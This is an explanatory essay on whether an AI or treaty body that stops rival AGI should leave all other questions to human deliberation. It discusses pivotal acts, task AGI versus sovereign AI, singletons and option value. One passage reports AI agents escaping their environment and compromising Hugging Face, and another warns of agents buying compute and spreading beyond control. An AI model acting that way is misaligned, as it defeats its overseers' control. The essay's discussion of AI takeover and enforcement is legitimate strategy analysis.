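# Should an enforcer that prevents rival AGI leave every other question to human deliberation?

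## What is a narrow enforcer, and what would it leave alone?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies say they intend to build it. Some researchers fear that an AGI with goals its makers did not intend could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They think one careful group building AGI safely would not be enough, because a careless group may build another a few months later. Some of them conclude that somebody will have to be able to stop everyone else from building AGI.

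An enforcer is an AI system, a state or an institution strong enough to make a ban on rival AGI hold worldwide. Rival AGI is any AGI that someone builds without the enforcer's permission. Under a narrow mandate, the enforcer prevents rival AGI and does nothing else. A broad mandate also covers other dangers, such as engineered plagues, or pursues positive goals, such as ending poverty. Supporters of the narrow mandate want people to settle all the other questions themselves, later and with more knowledge. No such enforcer exists. It might one day be an AI, or a treaty body like the international agency that Keep the Future Human proposes, which would set legally binding limits on computation for AI.

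The term AGI has no single agreed meaning. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, cites a 1997 definition from writing on international security, which describes systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind preferred a scale of five levels, starting at parity with an unskilled person. An enforcer would have to choose a definition, and a ban based on OpenAI's might already have required taking a product off the market. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

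The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a wider term for supreme power of this sort, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person) or even a moral code that everybody finds it in their interest to follow. Bostrom also imagines a machine that stays almost undetectable in daily life and acts "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", which is close to a narrow enforcer. However, a treaty agency that could close data centres but had no say over taxes or borders would be an enforcer without being a singleton. An AI able to find and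 stop every secret AGI project on Earth probably would be a singleton, even if it never interfered with taxes or borders, because Bostrom's definition depends on what the agency can do.

### Before and after the ban

A narrow enforcer would end the acute risk period, the time during which someone could destroy the world with AGI at short notice. It would then maintain the stable period, when people can consider lasting decisions without that threat. Both terms appear in a 2017 strategy outline by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

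In the meantime, people are supposed to avoid lock-in, which means entering a state that society is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every internal challenge. A tyranny with those tools would be a lock-in, and so would a well-meant constitution that nobody could ever amend.

The most ambitious proposal for the stable period is the long reflection, in which humanity would work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). William MacAskill, who promoted it with Ord, describes it in an essay for the research group Forethought as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life. He now treats it as one version of viatopia, his term for any position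 from which humanity can steer towards excellent futures without yet knowing what they look like. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry records estimates of how long it might last, with "thousands or millions" of years from Wei Dai and perhaps a million from MacAskill.

Ord places the long reflection after a first stage, existential security, which the EA Forum defines as a stable state of negligible existential risk. A narrow enforcer does not meet that condition, because it removes only one source of existential risk and leaves others, such as engineered pandemics, as likely as before. The stable period it secures is therefore more dangerous than the world Ord has in mind.

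### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the step that ends the acute risk period a pivotal act. The term dates from 2015 and comes from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend). It originally covered any event that makes a large difference a billion years later, whether good or bad, including an AI wiping out humanity. Researchers found that this left them without a precise term for the good cases alone, so since late 2021 Arbital's *Pivotal act* page has reserved the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and used "existential catastrophe" for the bad cases.

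The standard is deliberately high. Curing cancer does not meet it, because the danger from AI would remain the same. An AI that copied fifty human researchers into software and ran them ten thousand times faster would meet it, since they could then do decades or centuries of unhurried work on alignment. An AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences would also meet it. A unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

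Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which black aces are disastrous superintelligences and red aces are good ones. Dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. According to Arbital, a joker that permanently kept any ace from coming up would be astronomically significant, but not necessarily good. A permanent enforcer would be such a joker, since it would block disastrous superintelligences and, unless it gave someone permission, good ones too.

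People soon began to use the term more loosely. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Raemon (2022) complained on the forum LessWrong that others were applying it to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay does qualify if it comes with a second plan. For example, six years is enough if some other project will secure the future as long as humanity survives until then. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as people need, and the commenter thought Yudkowsky's own examples were open-ended in this way. Raemon accepted the point and added that the people using the term loosely had no second plan.

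Other readers wanted to drop the term "pivotal act". One argued that it draws an artificial line through the space of possible actions and tempts people towards heroics, whereas engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of defence. The reply was that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads to a good future without some deliberate major step. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a middle position: humanity may need to change course, but many people and institutions could do this together, with less extreme risk than if a single actor did it. Johannes C. Mayer (2023), by contrast, objected in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* to readers who hear "pivotal act" and think of using AGI to take over the world.

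The dispute over delay is the one that matters for a narrow enforcer. If its ban lapses after ten years and nobody has used that time to reduce the risk, the enforcer has only postponed the acute risk period, which is not a pivotal act in Arbital's sense.

### An AI with one task and an AI with a free hand

If the enforcer is an AI, its builders can choose between a task-based AGI and what Bostrom calls a sovereign. A task-based AGI, or "genie" in Bostrom's terms, follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope that a bounded amount of effort completes it and further effort gains nothing. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue long-term goals in the world.

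The Alignment Forum's *Task AGI* entry gives several reasons why the genie might be easier to make safe. It can stop and ask its users when an order is ambiguous. It needs only as much power as the task requires, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Its tasks come to an end. Its users also have less to specify, since it is hard to describe "cure cancer" in a way that rules out dead patients and other side effects, but surely harder to describe everything that matters. The entry describes the gain as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The hope is that such a genie could still perform a pivotal act, and stopping rival AGI is one of the few candidates.

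Unlike curing cancer, though, enforcement has no natural end, because a ban on rival AGI has to hold everywhere, day after day. To make it a task that can be finished, the machine could be told to destroy the means of building AGI all at once. It could also be given a long series of small orders it can finish, such as inspecting one data centre or shutting down one cluster of processors. The second approach leaves people in command of an extremely powerful machine for as long as the ban lasts. The Alignment Forum entry counts this moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of a task AGI, since people are tempted whenever they use a genie, whereas with a sovereign they are tempted mainly while building it.

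A sovereign could also have a narrow mandate. Its builders would give it one lasting goal, preventing rival AGI, and let it decide entirely for itself how to do so. They would escape the daily temptation, but they would have to get that goal right before switching the machine on.

### Two reasons for keeping the mandate small

Writers who want a minimal enforcer often have a technical reason. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that developers should build in only the capabilities the job requires, because each additional one they have to align adds difficulty and new points of failure. By "minimal aligned AGI" he meant an AGI with minimal capabilities and full alignment work, though some readers had thought it meant one with the bare minimum of alignment work.

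The other reason, and the one at issue here, is political. Each prohibition an enforcer imposes takes a question away from people, so an enforcer with one prohibition leaves them more to decide than an enforcer with ten. This would be true of a treaty body that used no AI, and also of a perfectly aligned superintelligence, to which the technical reason would no longer apply.

In practice the two reasons can support different machines. Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act, which he says he does not propose, is a swarm of tiny machines that melts every graphics processor on Earth. "Melt them all" is a simpler instruction than "find the projects that are building AGI and leave the hospitals and film studios alone", but it takes far more away from people. An AI that can find a hidden AGI project anywhere on the planet also has most of what it needs to find a hidden weapons laboratory. Prohibiting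 weapons work too might therefore add little technical difficulty, although the machine would still have to tell it from vaccine work. In that case, the technical reason would be a weak argument for leaving weapons out.

An AI enforcer whose narrow mandate excludes coups and plagues would very likely still be able to do something about them. Arbital's *Limited AGI* page explains that limits are hard to build in because particular abilities come out of a general architecture, and an AGI has no separate module for thinking about cars that its designers could make cleverer than the module for planes.

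### Mandate, means and duration

An enforcer can be narrow in what it forbids, what it may do to enforce the ban, or how long it operates. Arbital's entry on an AI that prevents hostile superintelligences touches on all three. The AI's mandate is to prevent them, and "in the nice case" it would do so only temporarily and with only acceptable collateral damage.

An enforcer can be narrow in its mandate, its means or its duration without being narrow in the others. The swarm that melts processors has a tiny mandate but uses brutal means. An agency that read all private correspondence in search of AGI research would forbid only one thing, but people who know that somebody is reading their letters may not deliberate very freely. A moratorium, which lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, is narrow in duration even if it forbids a lot. The argument about human deliberation is mainly about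 the mandate, but wide means or a permanent term can undermine the deliberation that a narrow mandate was meant to protect.

### Five open matters

Take, then, an enforcer that reliably stops rival AGI and leaves five other matters to people:

- Weapons of mass death. States and private groups may build engineered pathogens, nuclear arsenals or weapons based on nanotechnology, provided that they build no rival AGI on the way.
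- Seizures of political power. The enforcer does not step in when an officer overthrows a government or a company comes to own one. The awkward case is a coup against the people who run the enforcer, because if it permits that, it may lose its one prohibition too.
- The legal status of digital minds. These could be AGIs that the enforcer has permitted, human minds copied into software, or lesser systems that may nevertheless have feelings. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill imagined trillions of AI beings living alongside people and complained that nobody has a vision of how to do this ethically. The law article *AI rights for human safety* makes a case for granting AIs rights, on the ground that both sides gain far more from trade than from war. A reader asked whether capable AGIs with property rights would not soon own everything.
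- Claims to resources in space. *How to make the future better* describes how a country or company with a temporary lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system, perhaps a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the sun, and outgrow all others without firing a shot. The essay suggests delaying widespread extraction and settlement to keep options open.
- Competition and persuasion that shape public opinion. Firms, governments and movements may compete as hard as they like for attention and belief, with whatever AI tools the ban still allows.

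Most of this list also appears in Bostrom's essay, but as reasons to want a singleton. He argues that a singleton could prevent arms races, a wasteful race to colonise space, the capture of a decisive advantage by one state or clique, and evolutionary competition that ends in a world nobody would want. A narrow enforcer might be as strong as a singleton, but it would forgo nearly all of those benefits. In return, it offers some protection against the danger Bostrom weighs against them, that a singleton might go bad. A state that goes bad may lose its people to emigration or fall behind its neighbours, but a singleton has no neighbours, so the whole civilisation goes bad with it. An enforcer that holds to one prohibition has fewer ways to harm everyone through its mistakes.

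## How does the argument for a narrow mandate run?

The political case for a narrow enforcer comes mainly from people at MIRI. Its chief sources are the strategy outline that MIRI published in 2017 and an essay by its executive director at the time, Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). Written out in steps, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody now knows what a good long-run future would be.
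2. Rival AGI could end all human deliberation, soon and irreversibly.
3. Other matters can wait, or human institutions can handle them.
4. Each further prohibition writes a contested judgement into something very hard to undo.
5. People who have time and safety will judge better than people can now.

Conclusion: the enforcer should prohibit rival AGI and nothing else.

The danger from rival AGI is the reason for having an enforcer. Not knowing what a good future looks like is a reason to leave other questions open, but only if people will know more later. If they never will, they may as well decide now. The argument also relies on the claims that other matters can wait, so little is lost by leaving them alone, and that prohibitions are hard to undo, so adding them is risky.

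MIRI and Soares assert premises 1, 2 and 5 in roughly these words. Premises 3 and 4 are reconstructions. Neither source states them in this form, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

### A plan worked out backwards

MIRI published its outline in a fundraising post. The staff started with the outcome they wanted and worked backward, asking how each step would most likely come about, until they reached something people could do immediately.

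MIRI wanted a future in which humanity has worked out what is best for all sentient beings and brings it about. People would first need a stable period in which to gain the knowledge and abilities to reach sound conclusions. Before that period could begin, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, because MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under strong time pressure to turn out catastrophically badly. A project with a large lead over its competitors would therefore build an AGI that carries out limited tasks, and use it for a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs that are enough to end the danger.

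MIRI knew of no project fit to do this. MIRI's conditions for such a project included trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. Bensinger later explained that the second condition was partly about moral humility, meaning that the people in charge should not rush to carry out every idea that sounds good to them.

The outline sets an order of events, with safety first and lasting choices last, but it doesn't list what an enforcer may forbid. MIRI described the danger that must be removed first as "acute existential risks", in the plural.

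### Soares on moral hazard

Five years later, Soares answered an objection he often heard, that a small part of humanity should not have so much control over everyone's future. He agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but he saw none coming and had a low opinion of committees. He concluded that whoever can prevent the catastrophe will have to do it, but that they must not go on to decide how the future goes. He asked readers who see no harm in a modern society locking in its values to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs two thousand years ago.

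Soares calls humanity's situation an enormous moral hazard. Here the term means roughly that people who hold the fate of the world are tempted to shape it to their own taste. He thinks they can't do nothing, because then the world ends. He wants them to remove the threat from AGI and then pass the larger question to "some healthy process that allows for moral growth". He doesn't specify the process, though he does not think an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would realistically work.

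He gives several reasons for expecting the handover to go well. Science has often solved problems that looked hard. Researchers have already made progress on how to pass on the decision, and he sees many careful ways of doing it. Most people would do badly by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, so they have reason to leave room for growth. All the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future. Finally, a group that manages to align an AGI must be unusually competent and sane, and he thinks such people are also more willing to give up control.

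That last reason depends on how hard alignment is. Success is some evidence of good character if only extremely careful people can achieve it, but much weaker evidence if an ordinary company can do so with enough money and luck. Researchers may also not be in command, so their attitudes may not settle the matter. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* assumes that a privately developed AGI will by default be aligned to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance. Even if it is aligned to the system of governance, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it.

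### Bensinger on the stable period

In forum discussions in 2022, Bensinger, who helped to edit Soares's essay, described the stable period more fully. In his account, the period ends when humanity has worked out how to make the long-term future go well.

To reach the stable period, he wants developers to aim for what he calls strawberry alignment, which is enough control over an AGI to have it safely put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells. He thinks stopping rival AGI is about as hard. A more ambitious target is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then acts on it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends a task AGI for a project's first AI and suggests extrapolated volition only for the second, as a target that everyone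 in the project might accept. One reason for that order comes from Bensinger, who believes that a rushed attempt at extrapolated volition that came out 95 per cent right would carry a far greater risk of vast suffering than a limited machine that was 95 per cent right.

One critic replied that the waiting is the dangerous part, because people who hold a task AGI and stop everyone else from building one have become a kind of world government and will be tempted to use it for purposes unrelated to unsafe AGI. The critic would rather see researchers work out the theory of extrapolated volition before AGI arrives, with help from the AI of the near future. Bensinger answered that stopping rival AGI only gives humanity the option of waiting. If researchers work out the theory quickly, people can act on it quickly. He granted that the position would be fragile and that people could ruin it, for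 example by using more of the AGI's abilities than anyone can yet align, locking in contemporary values, or hastily settling on a wrong account of moral progress.

Neither Bensinger nor Soares wants delay for its own sake. Soares notes that a short reflection is better than a long one if it is enough, and that it might take little calendar time if uploaded humans or aligned AIs did much of the thinking. Bensinger thinks very fast copies of human minds could finish the entire long reflection in a few years.

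Using fast-thinking digital minds as a shortcut to deliberation creates a difficulty for a narrow mandate. Before these minds could deliberate, somebody would have to decide how many of them to make, who controls them and whether anyone may switch them off. A narrow enforcer leaves the legal status of digital minds, among other questions, for later, but under this plan people would need at least a provisional answer at the start.

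### Ignorance about the good future

MIRI claimed that people can say very little with confidence about desirable long-term outcomes. Anyone who rushes to lock in a conception of the best future is likely to get both the conception and its implementation wrong. Many Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery and did not feel ignorant about it, which gives present-day readers reason to think they could also be wrong without feeling ignorant.

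The argument assumes that nobody yet has a reliable account of what makes a future good. Even if that is true, it may give the conclusion little support. Nobody needs to know what the best future looks like to forbid the release of an engineered plague. Ignorance is therefore a strong reason to keep an enforcer from pursuing positive goals, but a much weaker reason to keep it from preventing obvious disasters.

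A commenter on Soares's essay, quinn, had trouble with the same distinction. In two talks, quinn had argued that the risk of lock-in obliges people to fight only against bad outcomes and never for a particular good one. But torture remains possible in a future that people leave free, and quinn counted abolishing suffering as a positive goal. The offer quinn dreaded most was a button that would both end suffering and lock in quinn's own opinions about flourishing.

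### Why rival AGI is the exception

A ban on rival AGI is also contested and would be hard to undo. Some people want AGI soon, for the medicines it might bring or for the money. The ban therefore needs a justification that other prohibitions lack, so the danger from rival AGI must be both imminent and irreversible.

MIRI wrote in 2017 that if AGI carries a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next few decades, people will have to respond under time pressure. In *Minimality principle*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagined later AGIs destroying the world six months after the first one. In 2022, Bensinger put most of his probability on AGI arriving within decades, mentioning eight and 25 years as examples. He also expected that people would one day be able to train an AGI that destroys the world on a mass-market personal computer.

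Events in 2026 support part of the premise. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on advanced models after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. The incident is good evidence that a company can lose control of its agents, but much weaker evidence that humanity could lose control of everything permanently, as the premise requires. Axios also quoted the Treasury's view that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". As long as governments reason this way, voluntary restraint is unlikely to replace an enforcer.

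An enforcer is not urgently needed if AGI is a century away, if AGI turns out to be easy to align, or if defenders can contain the systems that go wrong. The argument would then support having no enforcer at all, because nothing would justify a narrow enforcer's single ban.

Haydn Belfield, another commenter on Soares's essay, accepted the danger but thought it risky to plan on a pivotal act. He preferred that states negotiate an agreement before anyone deploys AGI. Bensinger objected that most such hopes seem to take about fifty years to realize, while humanity might have only one to five years between AI that matches top scientists and AI that surpasses them all. Belfield replied with examples of faster arms control agreements. Strategists developed the main ideas behind nuclear deterrence around 1960, and the superpowers reached an agreement in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological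 weapons in 1968, and states signed it in 1972. The New START treaty took about two years.

An agreement of this kind, with monitoring and penalties, would itself be an enforcer. So Belfield and Bensinger disagree about who could enforce a ban in time, and much less about whether somebody should. Andrew Critch also favours many actors over one in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, and he objects even to intending to carry out a single decisive act.

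### What can wait

Neither MIRI nor Soares argues that weapons, coups or claims in space can wait. Soares comes closest when he writes that humanity can take its time once there is no risk of anyone destroying the world with AGI tomorrow. That is true only if nothing else is about to destroy the world or permanently settle its future. Bensinger does not seem to have assumed this, since in a 2021 discussion he described pivotal acts as making sure that random people cannot suddenly kill everyone "with AGI or bioweapons or what-have-you". His description and MIRI's plural "risks" suggest that the enforcer would also deal with bioweapons.

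The premise combines two different claims, that other problems can wait or that human institutions can handle them. Some matters might be able to wait, such as property rights in distant star systems, at least until somebody can reach them. The response to an engineered plague can't wait, so in that case the argument relies on health agencies, police forces and treaties to cope.

Soares's low opinion of institutions is hard to reconcile with a narrow mandate. He wants a small group to act because he expects committees to do badly, but a narrow enforcer would leave plagues to much the same committees. A defender could answer that institutions are mainly slow, and that a ban on rival AGI gives them the decades they need. The extra time would help with problems that develop over decades, but it would do little about a plague that spreads within weeks.

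A ban on rival AGI might also reduce the other problems. Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, and his colleague Thomas Larsen. They recommend a deal between all the major powers so that superintelligence arrives over many years, perhaps a decade, rather than in one. They expect the slower pace to reduce the danger of losing control of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and mass unemployment, and to give governments more time to make policy. If most future coups and new weapons would depend on AGI, a narrow enforcer would prevent many of them without a rule against either. It would not prevent coups or weapons that people can manage without AGI, or with the weaker AI that the ban still allows.

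This premise can be true of some matters and false of others. If it is false of engineered plagues, the argument no longer shows that the enforcer should ignore them, but it may still show that the enforcer should stay out of elections.

### What is hard to undo

Soares does not want any one group, whether a company, a state or a whole people, to permanently impose its own moral views on the future. The fourth premise extends his worry to prohibitions, including modest ones. Without that premise, the designers of an enforcer could add a dozen bans in case they prove useful and drop the bad ones later.

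A ban is likely to last once the enforcer imposes it. By definition, the enforcer is strong enough to overcome anyone who resists. A sovereign AI will pursue the goal its builders gave it, and perhaps nobody will be able to change that goal. If the enforcer is an agency, its staff and the states that benefit from its rules will probably defend them. A task AGI that works on daily human orders is different, since its users could lift a ban by no longer ordering the machine to enforce it. They could add a ban just as easily, so the premise that bans last is weakest for the design whose mandate would be easiest to widen.

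People also disagree more about some prohibitions than others. Hardly anyone defends releasing a plague, but people disagree about the boundary of a ban, because someone has to decide which virus research it covers and whose laboratories inspectors may enter. The premise would be false for a ban whose boundary nearly everyone accepted, or for one that reliably lapsed on a set date.

The ban on AGI itself might be the hardest to lift. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky proposed an open-ended treaty against superintelligence, although they seem to want people to build it eventually. An enforcer set up on those terms would need some procedure for deciding when to lift the ban.

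### Better judgement later

MIRI hoped that decision-makers would use the stable period to develop better judgement and reasoning, and to fully solve the alignment problem for AI that acts on its own. Bensinger expects that people will need decades of experience with working AGI systems and the equivalent of centuries of progress on questions such as how the human brain encodes morality. If he is right, people can get much of what they now lack through ordinary research, given enough time.

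Soares writes that moral progress is real, and the premise depends on this. If moral opinions change without improving, waiting would give later generations more factual knowledge but not better values.

The premise would also be false if people wasted the time or never actually got it. Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* suggests the second could happen because those who control the enforcer may have their own motives to act fast once outside rivals are gone. Even if people use the time well, waiting loses something, and whether the loss is worth accepting depends on option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. For Bensinger, the loss is mostly energy in the wider universe, as stars burn their fuel or move out of reach.

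### What Soares actually asks for

Soares asks people to end the acute risk period before they make any lasting decision, not to rush afterwards, and to hand over to a healthy process. His rule is about how long a decision lasts, whereas a narrow mandate limits what the enforcer's decisions cover. He never writes that an enforcer should forbid only rival AGI.

A policy can satisfy Soares's rule and break a narrow mandate, or the reverse. A five-year ban on the most dangerous virus research would break a narrow mandate but might be compatible with his rule. A permanent ban on AGI without exceptions would fit a narrow mandate but break his rule, because it would settle for all time whether humanity may use AGI. Getting from his rule to a narrow mandate requires the two reconstructed premises, that extra prohibitions tend to become permanent and that the world can do without them in the meantime.

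The healthy process also doesn't have to be human deliberation in the ordinary sense. Soares avoids discussing extrapolated volition because he finds that many people mistake it for another political faction. But he expects anyone who thinks hard about the problem to reinvent ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had decades ago. In a footnote, he guesses that an AI acting on his own extrapolated wishes would do much the same as one acting on everybody's, for instance because his wishes would defer to humanity's. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes might well forbid many things.

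Yudkowsky's minimality principle supports a narrow mandate for technical reasons. He wants the first AGI to stop later AGIs using the least dangerous plan, meaning the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the machine, even if another plan has fewer steps that look risky. This is safety advice for people building their first AGI, when a slightly more powerful system is also slightly more dangerous.

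### The argument from legitimacy

The worry about small groups that Soares was responding to can itself support a narrow mandate. Suppose a company or a government acts alone to stop rival AGI, and says that everyone would otherwise have died. If that is true, it may justify the ban. It does not justify rules about coups, asteroids or the rights of digital minds, because nothing forced the group to decide those questions, and a small group has especially little claim to decide them when it doesn't have to.

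The strength of this argument depends on who the group is. Forethought treats the first AGI project as a de facto world government. If the project is private and its chief executive does not seize control, power would rest with the company's largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society. Governments have far more legitimacy to exercise political power, and Forethought considers democracy the best approach to it that people have tried. A company would therefore have the strongest reason to keep its enforcer narrow. A democratic state has a better claim to decide for its own citizens, but people in other countries did not elect it.

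Other countries may also accept a narrow enforcer more readily, since it threatens fewer of their interests. A government that would fight an enforcer with plans for its religion or its borders might tolerate one that only stops AGI. Outsiders could more easily tell whether a narrow enforcer was keeping its word, because any open interference in another matter would be a breach. Bensinger argued in 2022 that it should not matter much to anyone who stops the spread of AGI, since everybody gains if somebody does and the universe has more than enough resources for all. That is reassuring only if whoever acts does not impose their own values afterwards, and a narrow mandate is one way to promise that they won't.

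Other governments would still judge the enforcer by what it could do. Discussing Yudkowsky's example of using tiny machines to melt every graphics processor, one reader expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and use its AGI for other things. Yudkowsky replied that it would probably not be much harder to have the machines melt other things, or to credibly threaten to. That might protect the team, but it would also confirm what the governments feared. When Yudkowsky mentioned an emergency pact with Singapore, the same reader answered that major governments would be very tempted to take the AGI from such a small state.

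The argument from legitimacy has less force against an enforcer that many states have set up by treaty. No state has acted alone, and states that agreed to ban rival AGI could ban engineered pathogens the same way. The enforcer could then legitimately enforce only what its members had authorised, which might be one prohibition or several.

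## When is it worth keeping a question open?

Supporters of a narrow mandate expect people to know more later, so they want most questions to stay open until then. Economists have worked out when this kind of waiting is worthwhile, mostly by thinking about forests, lakes and the climate. They call the gain from waiting "option value". Option value is sometimes zero, and it can also count in favour of a prohibition.

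### A forest near Paris

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. No later government could bring the old forests back. A planner who doesn't know how much future Parisians will value the forests might build the road if its benefits exceed an average estimate of that value. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

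The other source of the idea is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) later gave a simple version of their model. In the first of two periods, a landowner either develops a piece of land or leaves it alone. Development is permanent, so only an owner who waits can choose again in the second period. The owner makes that choice after learning, at the start of the period, how much developed land and preserved land are worth.

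The owner could estimate the value of waiting in a careless way. She would work out the average value of the land if developed, do the same for the land if preserved, and take the larger figure. But if she expects to learn the facts before she chooses, she will pick the better use in every case, so she should average the better outcomes instead. Option value is the difference between the two estimates:

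option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D and P are the second-period values of the land if developed and if preserved, and E is the average over everything the owner might find out. The difference is never negative, because an owner who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as one who chooses before. It is zero if the owner would make the same choice whatever she found out. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have used the careless method.

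A positive option value does not mean that waiting is right. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accused Myrick Freeman of confusing option value, which is never negative, with the overall advantage of preserving a piece of land, which can be negative. If building on the land would earn enough in the first period, the owner should build at once, even though she loses the chance to learn. Arrow and Fisher had already warned that an irreversible action can still be worth taking. Supporters of a narrow mandate therefore have to weigh what people will learn by waiting against what goes wrong in the meantime.

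### What waiting requires

Keeping a question open has option value only if people learn something that bears on it, can act on what they learn, and still have the choice when they do. Fisher makes a similar point about firms. A company that can postpone building a factory until it sees next year's prices holds something like a financial option to buy a share. Neither the ability to postpone nor the information gained by waiting would be valuable without the other.

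Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that new observations have no economic value if they leave everyone's beliefs unchanged. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, treats the chance to learn as an ingredient of option value separate from uncertainty and irreversibility. A century of debate that left everyone's opinions unchanged would therefore produce no option value, however free and peaceful it was.

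Moral questions raise a further difficulty. In Fisher and Hanemann's model, a government can learn about values as well as about nature. It may discover, for example, that later generations care a lot about a lake, or hardly at all. The model treats a change in what people want as information. But Soares is counting on moral progress. If people came to approve of a practice only because they had grown up with it, the model would count a benefit, but Soares would have no reason to think that anyone had learned anything.

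People may also learn something and be unable to use it. If they discover that a practice is harmful, ordinary governments may be able to stop it. But if only the enforcer is strong enough to do so, and its mandate doesn't cover the practice, people would first have to widen the mandate. A narrow mandate therefore has less option value if nobody can ever amend it.

The choice also has to remain available until the knowledge arrives. Fisher and Hanemann call a period critical if a government that fails to act in it could never gain by acting later, whatever it learned afterwards. In a critical period, the prospect of learning more is a reason to act now, because acting is the only way to keep a choice. A period can be critical even if people could physically undo the damage later. As Fisher and Hanemann note, a government that allows a steel mill beside a lake could later have it converted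 into a bowling alley, but the period is still critical if that would never be worth doing. Conversely, the loss of a lake's trout is permanent, yet it might not matter enough to make the period critical. Whether a period is critical therefore depends on people's values as well as on biology.

In the EA Forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) describes reversibility as a matter of degree. Some effects fade once people stop causing them, some fade only if people work against them, and some hardly fade at all. Delay can also permanently remove an opportunity, for example when a law is up for revision only once. MichaelA sees no point in postponing a decision if you will later face the same choice or a worse one with no better information.

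In one sense every loss is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of somebody who plays tennis instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Delaying an oil project by five years also causes a permanent loss. Since a prohibition and the lack of one both have irreversible effects, it is more useful to ask how much each limits later choices.

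### Learning by trying

In the cases so far, people learn more while they wait. Sometimes they can learn only by acting, and then the argument can favor acting. Fisher and Hanemann considered this case in their 1985 paper because Freeman and others had raised it against Arrow and Fisher. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development, but they thought it was uncommon in practice because the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy. Biologists, for example, can find out whether a forest contains medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down.

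Both cases are likely to come up under an enforcer. Researchers can study much of the danger from a new virus without releasing it. But people probably can't find out what it is like to share a country with digital citizens without trying it somewhere. For questions like this, a worldwide ban would prevent the learning that was supposed to justify waiting.

However, it matters how much people need to try something to learn about it. If a few wells would reveal most of what there is to know, the company can drill those and leave the rest of the coast alone. MichaelA similarly suggests piloting a risky action in a smaller or more reversible form. An enforcer could allow a practice in one place and forbid it elsewhere, provided the practice doesn't spread on its own. This would add a prohibition beyond the one on rival AGI, but people might learn more than if the practice were allowed everywhere,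 because they could compare places with and without it.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

The owner of the forest can keep her choice open by doing nothing, because nobody else may build there and the trees will still be standing when she has made up her mind. But if an enforcer doesn't forbid a practice, anyone who likes the idea may go ahead, and they may destroy the other options before the question is settled.

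"Leaving a question open" can mean that nobody starts a practice until people have decided whether to allow it, or that anybody may start it while they are deciding. An enforcer with a narrow mandate allows everything except rival AGI while people are deciding. Option value favours a narrow mandate only where people can still stop a practice after it has begun.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper is about harm from failing to act, which they call a sin of omission. Prohibiting pollution of a lake is the more flexible choice, because a government can let the pollution resume if it learns that the lake was never in danger, but it can't go back if it allows the pollution and the lake is ruined. Lakes also don't recover by reversing the steps of their decline. Nutrients from sewage remain in the algae, which sink to the bottom and release them again, and by the time the water is clean, another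 species may have replaced the trout.

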